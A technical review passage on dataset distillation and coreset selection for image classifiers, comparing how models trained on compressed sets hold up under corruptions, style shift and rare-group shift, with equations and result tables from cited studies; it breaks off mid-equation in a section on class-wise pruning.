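# Robustness of distilled and selected training sets under corruption and distribution shift

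## Compressed training sets and the shifts they meet at test time

Dataset distillation, which many papers call dataset condensation, replaces a large training set with a very small synthetic one from which a model learns almost as well. Coreset selection, also called data pruning, is an older method that keeps a small subset of the real examples. Both save storage and training time. They appeal most to people who must train many models on the same data, as in the automated search for network designs, or who can keep only a little old data while a model learns new tasks.

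Researchers usually judge a compressed training set by clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images from the original data source that a model trained on the set classifies correctly. In practice, test images may be out of focus or may be drawings when the training images were photographs, and kinds of examples that were rare in training may be common. A model is robust to such a change if it loses little accuracy under it. Compression might make a model more robust by keeping only the most stable features of each class, or less robust by dropping the unusual examples the model needs.

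*Dataset Distillation* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2018) introduced the task by compressing the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into 10 synthetic images, one per digit. A small standard network trained on those 10 images reached 94% test accuracy, compared with 99% for the full set, but it had to start from one particular set of initial weights, known in advance. Networks with unknown random initial weights reached 80% with 100 synthetic images. The synthetic images need not look like digits, and those made for a single set of initial weights often look like noise.

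Most later work reports results on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images split evenly among ten classes. The usual measure of a distilled set's size is images per class (IPC). At 10 IPC, a distilled version of CIFAR-10 has 100 synthetic images, or 0.2% of the original number.

### The two-level problem

Write $T$ for the real training set, $S$ for the synthetic one, and $L_T(\theta)$ and $L_S(\theta)$ for the average loss on each of a network with weights $\theta$. Distillation is then an optimisation with another optimisation inside it:

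$$S^* = \arg\min_S \; L_T(\theta_S) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_S = \arg\min_\theta \; L_S(\theta)$$

The inner problem trains a network on $S$. The outer problem changes the pixels of $S$ so that the trained network has a lower loss on real data. In practice, the outer loss is an average over many random starting weights, because the weights a future user will start from are unknown.

The outer loss is computed only on the original training images, so it has no term for blurred pictures or sketches, and a rare group affects it only in proportion to its size. Any robustness in a distilled set is therefore a by-product, unless the designer changes the objective, for instance to the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen fraction of examples with the highest losses.

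Solving the problem as written is very expensive. Each synthetic pixel affects every step of the inner training run, so the derivative of the outer loss with respect to that pixel has to pass back through all of those steps. Lei and Tao (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Dataset Distillation*, write the dependence of the final weights on the weights after step $k$ as a long product:

$$\frac{\partial \theta^{(K)}}{\partial \theta^{(k)}} = \prod_{i=k+1}^{K} \frac{\partial \theta^{(i)}}{\partial \theta^{(i-1)}}$$

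Each small update to $S$ requires the computer to hold the whole run in memory and work backwards through it.

Wang and colleagues limited the inner run to one or a few steps and analyzed the effect of this shortcut in linear regression with $D$ input features, $M$ synthetic examples in a matrix $\tilde{X}$, a learning rate $\eta$ and a single training step. After that step, the weights still depend on the starting weights $\theta_0$ through the term $(I - \frac{\eta}{M}\tilde{X}^\top \tilde{X})\,\theta_0$. The result can be right for all starting weights only if the matrix in brackets is zero, which requires $M \geq D$. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so the linear case would need at least 3,072 synthetic examples. The bound does not carry over directly to deep networks that train for many steps, but it explains why designers settle for sets that work for typical starting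 weights.

### What the methods match instead

Most later methods drop the outer loss and match something cheaper, on the expectation that a good match will produce a good model.

Gradient matching began with DC, the method of Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *Dataset Condensation with Gradient Matching*. If two networks start from the same weights and every training step moves them the same way, they end in the same place. DC therefore adjusts the synthetic images until the loss gradient they produce points the same way as the gradient from real images of the same class:

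$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\left[\sum_{t} d\big(\nabla_\theta L_S(\theta_t),\, \nabla_\theta L_T(\theta_t)\big)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the sum, over output nodes, of one minus the cosine similarity between the two gradients at each node. The network then trains briefly on the updated images, and the procedure repeats, occasionally restarting from new random weights.

*Dataset Condensation with Differentiable Siamese Augmentation* (Zhao and Bilen, 2021) refines gradient matching with DSA, which applies the same random crop, rotation or colour change to the real and synthetic batches before comparing their gradients. Independent random changes would blur the synthetic images into an average of many crops. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (Kim et al., 2022) introduces another refinement, IDC, which computes the gradients on networks trained on real data,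 because a network trained on the tiny synthetic set soon fits it perfectly and its gradients on that set then vanish, leaving little to match.

Feature-distribution matching leaves out the inner training run altogether. Zhao and Bilen (2021), in *Dataset Condensation with Distribution Matching*, proposed DM, which passes real and synthetic images of one class through a randomly initialised network $\psi$ and brings their average features together:

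$$\min_S \; \mathbb{E}_{\psi}\left\| \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x \in T}\psi(x) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\psi(s) \right\|^2$$

DM was about 45 times faster than DSA on CIFAR-10 at 50 IPC. Zhao and Bilen also showed how DM relates to gradient matching. The average gradient in a network's last layer is a weighted average of features, with larger weights on images that the network classifies badly. DM weights all images equally, so it puts less emphasis on hard examples than gradient matching does.

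Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Improved Distribution Matching for Dataset Condensation* that DM's synthetic features had the right means but were scattered, so the classes overlapped. Their method, IDM, cuts each synthetic image into pieces and enlarges every piece to full size, which yields more features per stored image. It also uses partly trained networks alongside random ones and adds a classification loss to keep the classes apart.

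Training-trajectory matching compares longer stretches of training. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, argued that small errors in single-step matching pile up over a full run, and they confirmed it by experiment. Their method is MTT, which some papers call TM. It first trains many networks on the real data and saves their weights after every epoch. It then starts a student network from one of those saved points $\theta^*_t$, trains it for $N$ steps on synthetic images, and compares the result $\hat\theta_{t+N}$ with the weights that the original network had after a much larger number $M$ of steps on real images:

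$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\|\hat\theta_{t+N} - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}{\|\theta^*_t - \theta^*_{t+M}\|^2}$$

The denominator is the distance the original network's weights moved. Without it, the late epochs, in which the weights hardly move, would contribute almost nothing. MTT still has to backpropagate through training steps, but only $N$ of them.

None of these families scales easily to ImageNet-1K, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes. *Dataset Distillation via Drifting* (Cazenavette, Quan and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient and trajectory matching require too much computation at that size, while distribution matching runs but performs poorly. Large-scale work expanded rapidly with SRe2L ("Squeeze, Recover and Relabel"), which trains a classifier on the full data, then optimises images until the classifier classifies them correctly and its internal statistics resemble those for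 real images. The drifting method pulls each synthetic image towards real ones in a pretrained network's feature space and pushes it away from other synthetic images, without needing a classification objective. At 10 IPC, with soft labels (a teacher model's probabilities over all classes), a standard network trained on these images reaches just over 40% accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

### Other ways to store an image

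*Towards Principled Dataset Distillation* (2026) points out that what a method matches and how it stores the images are separate choices. FreD, from Shin and colleagues' *Frequency Domain-based Dataset Distillation* (2023), stores frequency coefficients instead of pixels. It keeps only the frequencies that account for most of the variance in the data, optimises those, and converts them back into an image for training. GLaD, from Cazenavette and colleagues' *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior* (2023), optimises the internal codes of a pretrained image generator. The generator turns the codes into pictures that are closer to natural images than pixels optimised directly would be.

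With these tricks, IPC measures only storage, and two sets with the same IPC can give a model quite different amounts of variety. Kim and colleagues, for example, divide each stored image into parts and enlarge each part into a separate training image. With a two-by-two division, a set that takes up the space of 10 images per class supplies 40.

### Selecting real images

A coreset method ranks the real images by some rule and keeps the top-ranked ones. Zhao and colleagues compared DC with random selection and three coreset methods. Herding takes the images nearest the centre of their class in a network's feature space. K-Center chooses images so that no image lies far from a chosen one, and forgetting picks images that a network learns and later gets wrong. When the selected set is very small, these rules can do worse than random selection. At 50 IPC on CIFAR-10, random selection reached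 43.4%, ahead of herding (40.4%), K-Center (27.0%) and forgetting (23.3%).

Distillation gives higher clean accuracy at these sizes. The DC figures below come from Zhao and colleagues, and those for the other distillation methods come from Cazenavette and colleagues. All use the same small convolutional network, though the MTT result also uses an extra preprocessing step.

| Training set | Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
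| --- | --- |
| Random selection, 10 IPC | 26.0% |
| Herding, 10 IPC | 31.6% |
| DC, 10 IPC | 44.9% |
| DM, 10 IPC | 48.9% |
| DSA, 10 IPC | 52.1% |
| MTT, 10 IPC | 65.3% |
| Full set, 5,000 per class | 84.8% |

Selected images remain photographs, with their natural backgrounds and flaws, while distilled images carry features of the networks used to make them. Liu and Du (2025), in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, list weak transfer to other network designs among the field's main limitations. This difference alone is a reason to study the robustness of the two kinds of set separately.

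### Kinds of shift

A corruption is a change to the test image that no attacker chose, such as blur, noise, fog or compression artefacts. An out-of-focus photograph of a dog has soft edges, but its label is still correct.

Domain shift means that the test data come from a source or style that is absent from the training data. For example, a model trained on photographs of dogs might have to recognise a dog in a pencil sketch.

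Under subpopulation shift, the test data contain the same groups as the training data but in different proportions. Suppose 95% of the waterbirds in a training set appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model can score well on this set by looking at the background, which is a spurious feature because it correlates with the label in training but may not when the model is used. If half the waterbirds in the test set appear against land, a model that relies on the background will do poorly on them.

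Adversarial perturbations are something else. An attacker computes a small change to the input in order to make a given model err. In the notation of Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, let $g(x)$ be the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The model withstands attacks of size $\varepsilon$ on the image $x$ only if

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} g(x + \delta) > 0$$

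where $\delta$ is the change and $\|\cdot\|_p$ measures its size. This is a worst case over every permitted change, and the worst change depends on the model. Fog is the same for every model. Good results against attacks therefore don't establish good results under corruption, and adversarial tests matter here only for comparison.

The word "robust" has several meanings in this literature. Some papers use it for distillation from mislabelled or poisoned data, where the training set is faulty but the test images may be clean. Liu and Du also discuss backdoor attacks under this heading, in which someone plants a hidden trigger in the data. Lei and Tao use it to describe a set's robustness to different initial weights. A distilled set can be robust in all these senses and still produce a model that fails on blurred photographs.

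### Measuring corruption and group failures

The standard corruption tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019 in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10 and the validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 types of corruption:

- Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
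- defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur
- snow, frost, fog and brightness
- contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types comes at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every image, or 750,000 images for CIFAR-10's test set of 10,000. The simplest summary is the average accuracy over all 75 versions.

The corruptions are applied only to test images. A fair test excludes them from both distillation and the training that follows, since otherwise it would measure robustness to corruptions the model was trained on. The separation is imperfect because colour jitter, a common training augmentation, changes brightness and contrast, which are two of the 15 corruption types.

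For subpopulation shift an average is the wrong summary, because a large group can hide a small one. Researchers instead define groups in advance, usually by label and spurious feature. In the bird example there are four: each kind of bird on each background. If $G$ is the set of groups, $D_g$ the test images in group $g$, and $f$ the model, then

$$\text{worst-group accuracy} = \min_{g \in G} \; \frac{1}{|D_g|} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_g} \mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$$

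where $\mathbf{1}[f(x) = y]$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Imagine 1,000 test images, of which 950 show a bird on its usual background and 50 do not. A model that gets 98% of the first kind right and 40% of the second has an average accuracy of 95.1%, yet its worst-group accuracy can be no higher than 40%. If the groups are simply the classes, the same formula gives worst-class accuracy. Where a dataset has no group labels, some researchers cluster the test images and take the lowest accuracy over the clusters, a measure called Cluster-min.

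## The case that compressed training sets keep their robustness

Distilled training sets may be robust because averaging keeps what the pictures of a class have in common and dilutes details specific to a few of them. Distribution matching (DM) fits its synthetic images to the average features of all 5,000 dog pictures in CIFAR-10, so a red sofa in one picture contributes only one part in 5,000. If that picture were in a random subset of ten, the sofa would be in a tenth of the dog pictures the model learns from. If noise or blur mainly disturbs such incidental details, a distilled set should beat a random subset of the same size on altered test images as well as on clean ones.

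### Distilled images against random photographs

Vahidian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Group Distributionally Robust Dataset Distillation with Risk Minimization*, made this comparison at 10 IPC. They trained models on random real images, on a set from IDC (which packs several images into each stored one) and on a set from GLaD (which uses an image generator). They then tested the models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 (ten ImageNet classes at 128 × 128 pixels), using the clean test images and copies with Gaussian noise, blur or inverted colours. They aimed to improve on IDC and GLaD with a method based on CVaR, so they had no reason to overstate the performance of the unmodified versions shown here.

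| Test images | Random | IDC | GLaD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 37.2% | 67.5% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 35.4% | 57.2% | 44.1% |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 29.4% | 48.3% | 36.9% |
| CIFAR-10, inverted colours | 9.5% | 25.6% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet-10, clean | 46.9% | 72.8% | 50.9% |
| ImageNet-10, noise | 42.6% | 65.8% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet-10, blur | 45.5% | 71.9% | 47.9% |
| ImageNet-10, inverted colours | 21.0% | 27.8% | 17.0% |

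IDC scores highest in every row by a wide margin. Its lead over random images on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 30 points on clean images to 22 under noise and 19 under blur, so it keeps most of its clean advantage. GLaD's lead is much smaller, and on inverted ImageNet-10 GLaD falls four points below random images. On inverted CIFAR-10, both GLaD and random images are at the level of guessing among ten classes, so that row is useful only for judging IDC. The averaging argument should also be weakest for colour inversion, because an average keeps a class's typical colours along with its typical shapes.

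Vahidian and colleagues also measured Cluster-min. On CIFAR-10 it was 31.4% for random images, 40.2% for GLaD and 63.3% for IDC, and the order was the same on ImageNet-10. They concluded that distillation itself contributes to robustness.

IDC's lead is probably not due to an unusually weak random baseline or simply to the extra pictures its packing supplies. The baseline's 37.2% is well above the 26.0% that Zhao and colleagues obtained from random selection at the same size. When Vahidian and colleagues gave the random subset 50 full-size images per class, it reached only 56.5% on clean CIFAR-10, 11 points behind IDC at 10 IPC. They did not report results for this larger subset under noise or blur.

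### All fifteen corruptions at one image per class

Testing only one kind of noise and one kind of blur is narrow. *Frequency Domain-based Dataset Distillation*, the 2023 paper that introduced FreD, reported an earlier experiment on the full CIFAR-10-C benchmark. The storage budget was one image per class, or 30,720 numbers for the whole training set. For rival methods, the paper used synthetic sets released by their developers.

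| Method | Clean | CIFAR-10-C, all severities | CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DC | 28.3% | 28.0% | 27.4% |
| DSA | 28.8% | 27.6% | 27.0% |
| MTT | 46.3% | 30.4% | 29.4% |
| IDC | 50.0% | 38.5% | 37.3% |
| FreD | 60.6% | 57.0% | 53.7% |

DC loses less than one point under the heaviest corruption. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the model is right only 28% of the time on ten classes and has little accuracy to lose. It probably relies on coarse colour and layout, which noise and blur leave mostly intact.

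The drops in accuracy for MTT and IDC are not reliable measures of the effect of corruption. MTT averages 32.3% under brightness changes, 14 points below its clean score. Brightness changes have little effect on the other early methods, and DC scores 28.4% with or without them. MTT's large drop therefore suggests that its clean and corrupted figures come from different set-ups. Part of the reason may be that MTT's published clean result used an extra preprocessing step that the FreD experiments leave out. IDC has a similar but smaller gap, with 39.3% under brightness changes and 50.0% on clean images.

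FreD's row is the best evidence here for the view, because the accuracy is fairly high and most of it survives. The paper's explanation is about the frequencies that FreD stores, which are wave patterns ranging from broad (low) to fine (high). For each class FreD ranks the patterns by their share of the variance,

$$\eta_{u,v} = \frac{\sigma^2_{u,v}}{\sum_{u',v'} \sigma^2_{u',v'}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{u,v}$ is the variance of the coefficient for pattern $(u,v)$ across the class's real images. At this budget FreD keeps the top 64 of 1,024 patterns in each colour channel, and most of them are broad. The corruptions that hurt classifiers often act on the fine patterns. A model trained on images that contain hardly any fine detail can't come to depend on it.

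Two further results in the paper fit this account. When FreD kept only high-frequency patterns, clean accuracy at the same budget was 14.3%, so fine detail alone is little help in identifying the class. At severity 5, FreD also scores higher under corruptions that mainly affect fine detail (54.4% for Gaussian noise, 57.1% for defocus blur and 58.5% for pixelation) than under those that change the broad patterns too (43.3% for fog and 41.6% for reduced contrast).

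FreD's robustness might instead come from having more varied images, since keeping 64 patterns out of 1,024 lets it fit 16 images per class into the space of one. The paper's results on ImageNet-Subset-C, which applies the same corruptions to ten-class subsets of ImageNet, count against this. The paper tests trajectory matching with three ways of storing images. On the ImageNette subset at 10 IPC, switching from plain pixels to IDC's packed images, which also provide more images per class, raised clean accuracy from 63.0% to 70.8% but lowered accuracy under corruption from 50.9% to 40.4%. FreD's storage raised both, to 72.0% and 55.2%.

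This supports the frequency account but fits less well with the general claim that compressed training sets keep their robustness. IDC, which clearly did best in the comparison with random photographs, does worse under corruption here than a simpler way of storing the same kind of distilled data. Robustness seems to depend on the method and how it stores images, rather than on distillation itself.

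Newer methods report gains on the same subsets. *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* (2026) introduces RETA, which mixes patches of real images into the synthetic ones and reselects the patches during distillation. At 1 IPC it reaches 40.1% on corrupted ImageNette and 42.7% on the clean version. *Distilling Dataset into Neural Field* (2025), which stores images as small networks that map coordinates to colours, also reports good robustness at 1 IPC. Scores are hard to compare across papers. The RETA table matches the FreD paper's figures for IDC, but it lists MTT at 28.0% on corrupted ImageNette, while the FreD paper lists 38.0%. It also omits FreD, which scored 51.2%. Neither table includes random photographs for comparison.

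### What a distilled set concentrates

A change of style is a harder test than noise or blur of whether a training set captures what defines a class, because noise and blur leave a picture's content in place. *Self-Supervised Representation-Guided Generative Dataset Distillation* (2026) distilled sets from ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested the resulting models on ImageNet-R, which shows 200 ImageNet classes as cartoons, paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Its method, SRG, beat two other generator-based methods, DiT and MGD3, at every set size, so the choice of distillation method matters for unseen styles too. But all three sets are synthetic, so we can't tell from this comparison whether any of them does better than real photographs would.

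A more basic problem is that averaging removes details that vary between images but keeps features that most of them share, including spurious ones. If most pictures of one dog breed show a beach, averaging preserves the beach as well as it preserves the dog.

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) shows this happening. The method makes synthetic images for training a linear classifier on top of a large pretrained network. One experiment used Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds whose training images pair each breed with certain backgrounds and whose test images break that pairing. Images distilled with the network DINO-v2 showed mostly recognisable dogs, while those distilled with MoCo-v3 showed almost nothing but backgrounds. This is consistent with the test accuracy of linear classifiers trained on the full training set, which was 78% with DINO features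 and 36% with MoCo features. Guessing would give 25%.

A distilled set concentrates whatever features the network used in distillation relies on. With a good network, these can be features of the object itself, such as a dog. The tests with noise, blur and inverted colours could not have revealed a set that concentrates background features instead, because none of them separates an object from its usual background.

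### Against the full dataset

The main objection to this evidence is that a compressed set can beat a random subset and still be less robust than the full dataset. Neither the table from Vahidian and colleagues nor FreD's CIFAR-10-C results include a model trained on the full dataset. The small convolutional network reaches 84.8% on clean CIFAR-10 after training on all the data, and FreD averages 57.0% on CIFAR-10-C. The full-data model would therefore have to lose roughly 28 points under corruption to fall to FreD's level. It might lose that much, but these experiments did not measure it.

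*A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation* (2023) included full-data models in its comparison. It distilled CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with DSA, DM, MTT and IDC, trained networks on the distilled sets for 2,000 epochs, and measured accuracy under increasingly strong perturbations of the test images. According to its text, three of the four methods overtook the full-data model on CIFAR-10 once the perturbation passed a certain strength. The full-data model's accuracy must fall steeply for this to happen, because it starts far ahead. At 50 IPC, the clean accuracy of a small convolutional network was 61.3% with DSA, 65.6% with DM, 71.6% with MTT and 75.2% with IDC, compared with 89.6% with the full data.

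The study calls the perturbations noise, but they came from DeepFool, an adversarial attack. For a model whose predicted class for an image $x$ is $\hat f(x)$, DeepFool looks for the smallest change $r$ that alters the prediction:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x + r) \neq \hat f(x)$$

The full-data model and the distilled ones were therefore tested on different altered images. The result suggests only that small changes designed to fool a model alter the full-data model's predictions more easily, and it is not evidence about random noise, fog or blur. It is also limited evidence about attacks, since several attacks in *DD-RobustBench* (2024) reduce the accuracy of models trained on distilled CIFAR-10 to below 1%.

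It is also unclear which three methods overtook the full-data model. The text names DM, DSA and MTT, but then says that MTT always had the worst robustness on both datasets. If MTT was the weakest of the four at every strength and still passed the full-data model, IDC must have passed it too, making four methods rather than three. Perhaps the third method was IDC, or perhaps MTT was the worst only at some strengths. On CIFAR-100 the text names only DSA and DM, so the claim is safest for those two. They also had the lowest clean accuracy of the four on CIFAR-10 at 50 IPC.

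Compression may not be why these models are robust. In the study, sets distilled with DM, MTT and IDC withstood DeepFool slightly better with DSA's matched augmentation than without it. The number of images per class had no strong effect. If compression made the models robust, the smallest sets should have produced clearly more robust models.

A defender of distilled sets can argue that they should be compared with equally small sets of real images, not with the full dataset. Someone with room for only ten images per class has to choose between ten distilled images and ten real ones. This happens in continual learning, where a model keeps a small store of old examples while it learns new classes. *Fixed Anchors Are Not Enough* tested such a store on ImageNet-1K, with between 200 and 1,000 images in total, and RETA's distilled images gave higher clean accuracy than random real ones at every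 size. The argument is a good one for that use, but it does not extend to every other use. *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that distilled data cannot replace real data in training outside the standard evaluation setting.

Even on the defender's own terms, random photographs are a low bar, and recent distilled sets don't always clear it. Mittal, Mehra and Kimball (2026), in *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification*, compared seven recent distillation methods with random selection and with stronger coreset methods. One of these, AUM, scores each real image by its average margin during training (the correct class's lead over the best-scoring other class). The selection then discards some of the hardest images, which are often mislabelled, and samples evenly across the remaining levels of difficulty. These are clean accuracies on ImageNet-1K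 with the standard network ResNet-18:

| Labels and set size | Random | Best of seven distilled sets | AUM coreset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary labels, 10 IPC | 9.3% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Ordinary labels, 50 IPC | 39.2% | 39.3% | 43.5% |
| Soft labels from one teacher, 10 IPC | 44.6% | 46.0% | 46.9% |
| Soft labels from one teacher, 50 IPC | 60.6% | 60.4% | 60.9% |

With ordinary labels, all seven distilled sets beat random images at 10 images per class (IPC), but five of the seven did worse than random images at 50 IPC. With soft labels, four of the seven did worse than random images even at 10 IPC. Soft labels from a teacher trained on the full dataset supply so much information that the choice of images matters much less.

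IDC and GLaD beat random photographs under noise and blur in a comparison with ten classes and 10 images per class, conditions that favour distillation. Mittal and colleagues found a similar advantage on clean ImageNette at that size with ordinary labels, where random images reached 44.9% and the best distilled set 60.0%. But a coreset chosen by clustering reached 57.8%. GLaD's lead over random photographs on ImageNet-10 was at most six points, with or without corruption, so a coreset as good as that one could well erase it.

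## The case that compression harms rare groups

A coreset can match a distilled set on average accuracy and still leave out the examples a model needs to classify a small group correctly. Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, has 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show a waterbird on land. That is about 5% of the waterbirds, so ten waterbirds picked at random have a 60% chance of including none on land. If none are on land, a model trained on those ten can learn to identify waterbirds by the water background, since every waterbird in its training set has one.

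Average accuracy barely falls when compression harms a rare group. If the test set has the same group proportions as the training set, misclassifying every waterbird on land lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

A random subset leaves out rare combinations by chance, but a method that prefers typical images, such as herding, does so systematically. Distilled sets can also favor typical images. In *Learnability-Guided Diffusion for Dataset Distillation* (2026), more than 80% of the images generated by DiT fell in the region the paper counts as easy for a classifier.

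### Ten datasets and five ways to score an example

*The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this argument for coresets. It uses eight image datasets and two text datasets, all with known spurious features such as backgrounds, nearby objects, colours or negation words. In one of them, Waterbirds, 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. When a random subset of Waterbirds was cut from 60% of the data to 10%, average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.3%, while worst-group accuracy fell from 67.3% to 40.5%.

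Most coreset methods first give each example a score for difficulty. The study compared five:

- EL2N trains a network briefly and measures the distance $\|p(x) - y\|_2$ between its predicted probabilities and the correct label.
- Uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities.
- Forgetting counts how often the network learns an example and then gets it wrong again.
- SelfSup groups the examples by their features in a pretrained network and measures how far each lies from the nearest cluster centre.
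- SupProto measures the distance from the centre of the example's own class.

A selection policy then turns scores into a coreset. The five policies keep the hardest examples, the easiest, those nearest the median, a spread across 50 levels of difficulty, or a random sample. For comparison, Dharmasiri and colleagues also drew random samples with equal numbers from each group, which requires group labels that people seldom have. They balanced the classes in every coreset and trained every model for the same number of steps, so smaller coresets did not shorten training.

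They measured the strength of a spurious correlation with the bias level. For a class $y$ and a spurious feature $a$, it is

$$\text{bias level} = \max_{y,a} \frac{P(a \mid y)}{P(a)}$$

A bias level of 1 means that the feature is equally common in every class. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds but only about 26% of all birds appear over water, so the bias level is 3.67. In a coreset with two classes of equal size, the bias level is at most 2, which it reaches when a background appears with only one class.

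EL2N and uncertainty were good at finding the examples that break the correlation. On UrbanCars-C, where nearby objects correlate with whether a car is urban or rural, the hardest 10% of examples by EL2N had a bias level of 1.54, compared with 1.92 for a random 10% and 2.0 for the easiest 10%. SelfSup and SupProto, which use only a pretrained network's features, were no better than chance at finding such examples on the more realistic datasets. Selecting by these two scores is therefore less likely to remove a bias or to strengthen one by accident.

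Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, offer an explanation for the behaviour of the loss-based scores. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and a background is simpler than a bird. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious feature and the real one, and let $\alpha$ be the share of examples that follow the correlation. In a simplified model of training, Fazla and Hashemi prove that if

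$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

then early in training the examples that follow the correlation have a loss below $\log 2$, the loss of an even guess between two classes, and the exceptions have a loss above it. An ordinary waterbird on land then looks hard, and a very odd waterbird on water looks easy.

Dharmasiri and colleagues next trained models on the coresets. These are the worst-group accuracies with 40% of the data, where the hardest and easiest examples are those picked by EL2N:

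| Dataset | Random | Group-balanced | Hardest | Easiest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 58.2% | 83.3% | 74.6% | 30.2% |
| Coloured MNIST | 62.0% | 84.4% | 87.2% | 0.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or out) | 73.8% | 78.5% | 78.5% | 58.6% |
| UrbanCars-B | 44.8% | 64.0% | 52.0% | 15.6% |
| UrbanCars-C (objects) | 52.0% | 61.6% | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| UrbanCars-A (both) | 16.8% | 50.4% | 23.2% | 7.2% |
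| NICO-spurious (scenes) | 44.0% | 40.0% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| CivilComments (text) | 77.4% | 72.0% | 63.0% | 43.2% |
| MultiNLI (text) | 60.5% | 57.6% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| CelebA hair | 58.9% | 71.1% | 38.3% | 79.0% |

Training on the easiest examples does worse than training on a random sample on nine of the ten datasets, often much worse. This is the strongest evidence that preferring typical examples harms rare groups. On Waterbirds, the easiest 40% still gives an average accuracy of 95.2%, 1.4 points below the random sample, so someone who checked only the average would see little wrong.

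CelebA hair is the exception. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and the spurious feature is gender, because most blond people in the data are women. Training on the easiest examples gives the highest worst-group accuracy, 79.0%, and training on the hardest gives the lowest, 38.3%. Average accuracy is about five points lower with the easiest examples than with random selection. Hair colour is a matter of degree, so many of the hardest examples may be borderline or mislabelled, although the experiment does not test this.

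The CelebA figures are also erratic. A model trained on a random sample scores 47.2% with 5% of the data, 75.6% with 10%, 58.9% with 40% and 73.3% with 60%. The score should not fall as the random sample grows, so part of this variation must be noise, and gaps of a few points in the table mean little.

### Why the least biased coresets can fail

A low bias level is not enough to make the hardest examples the best choice at every size. On Waterbirds, the hardest 10% of the data by EL2N gives a worst-group accuracy of 68.5%, well above the random sample's 40.5%, but the hardest 5% gives only 31.9%, against 44.7% for a random sample. The result is worse on MetaShift, where the model trained on the hardest 10% fails to learn the task at all. Its worst-group accuracy is 11.4% and its average accuracy is 42.9%, in a task with two classes.

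A very small set made of the hardest examples contains too many mislabelled images and images too unusual to help a model generalize. EL2N gives high scores to these as well as to exceptions that a model needs, such as waterbirds on land. A large coreset has enough ordinary examples to outweigh the unhelpful ones.

Dharmasiri and colleagues built coresets from Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C by fixing the number of images from each group and varying only which images they chose, so coresets of the same size had the same bias level. Choosing the hardest images within each group gave lower worst-group accuracy than choosing random or easy ones. Balancing the groups is not enough if the few images chosen from a group represent it poorly.

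They also tried milder policies, but no single policy worked everywhere. Dropping the hardest 3% before selection and keeping the examples nearest the median both helped where selecting the hardest examples had failed badly. The median policy raised the MetaShift result at 10% from 11.4% to 67.5%, but on Waterbirds at the same size it lowered worst-group accuracy from 68.5% to 47.2% because it reintroduced the correlation.

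A small training set need not harm rare groups if the group labels are known and the selection protects those groups. Training on group-balanced samples of Waterbirds gave 89.0% with 5% of the data but only 77.6% with 60%. The 5% sample holds about 60 images per group, so it can include all 56 waterbirds on land and stay nearly balanced. A larger sample has to add more birds on their usual backgrounds, which makes the groups unequal.

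### Hard classes and random pruning

Groups can also be whole classes, which need no extra labels. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) compared pruning methods by worst-class accuracy on standard datasets. One method, Dynamic Uncertainty, keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities vary most during training. It was arguably the best on average accuracy with VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it did very badly on the worst class. It removed a larger share of examples from the classes that were hardest for the model trained on the full dataset, and when it kept 10% of CIFAR-100, it removed some classes entirely.

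Some classes are harder than others even when they have the same number of images. *RCAP* (2026) gives cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 as an example. It also reports that RS2 and InfoBatch, newer methods that change the selection during training, still favour average performance over performance on the harder classes.

Vysogorets and colleagues used a very simple classifier to work out how much of each class to keep. Each example is a single number $x$. Two classes have normal distributions with means $\mu_0 < \mu_1$ and standard deviations $\sigma_0 < \sigma_1$, and the classifier predicts class 1 whenever $x$ exceeds a threshold $t$. The classifier then has an error rate of $R_0$ on class 0 and $R_1$ on class 1, given by

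$$R_0 = 1 - \Phi\big((t - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big), \qquad R_1 = \Phi\big((t - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)$$

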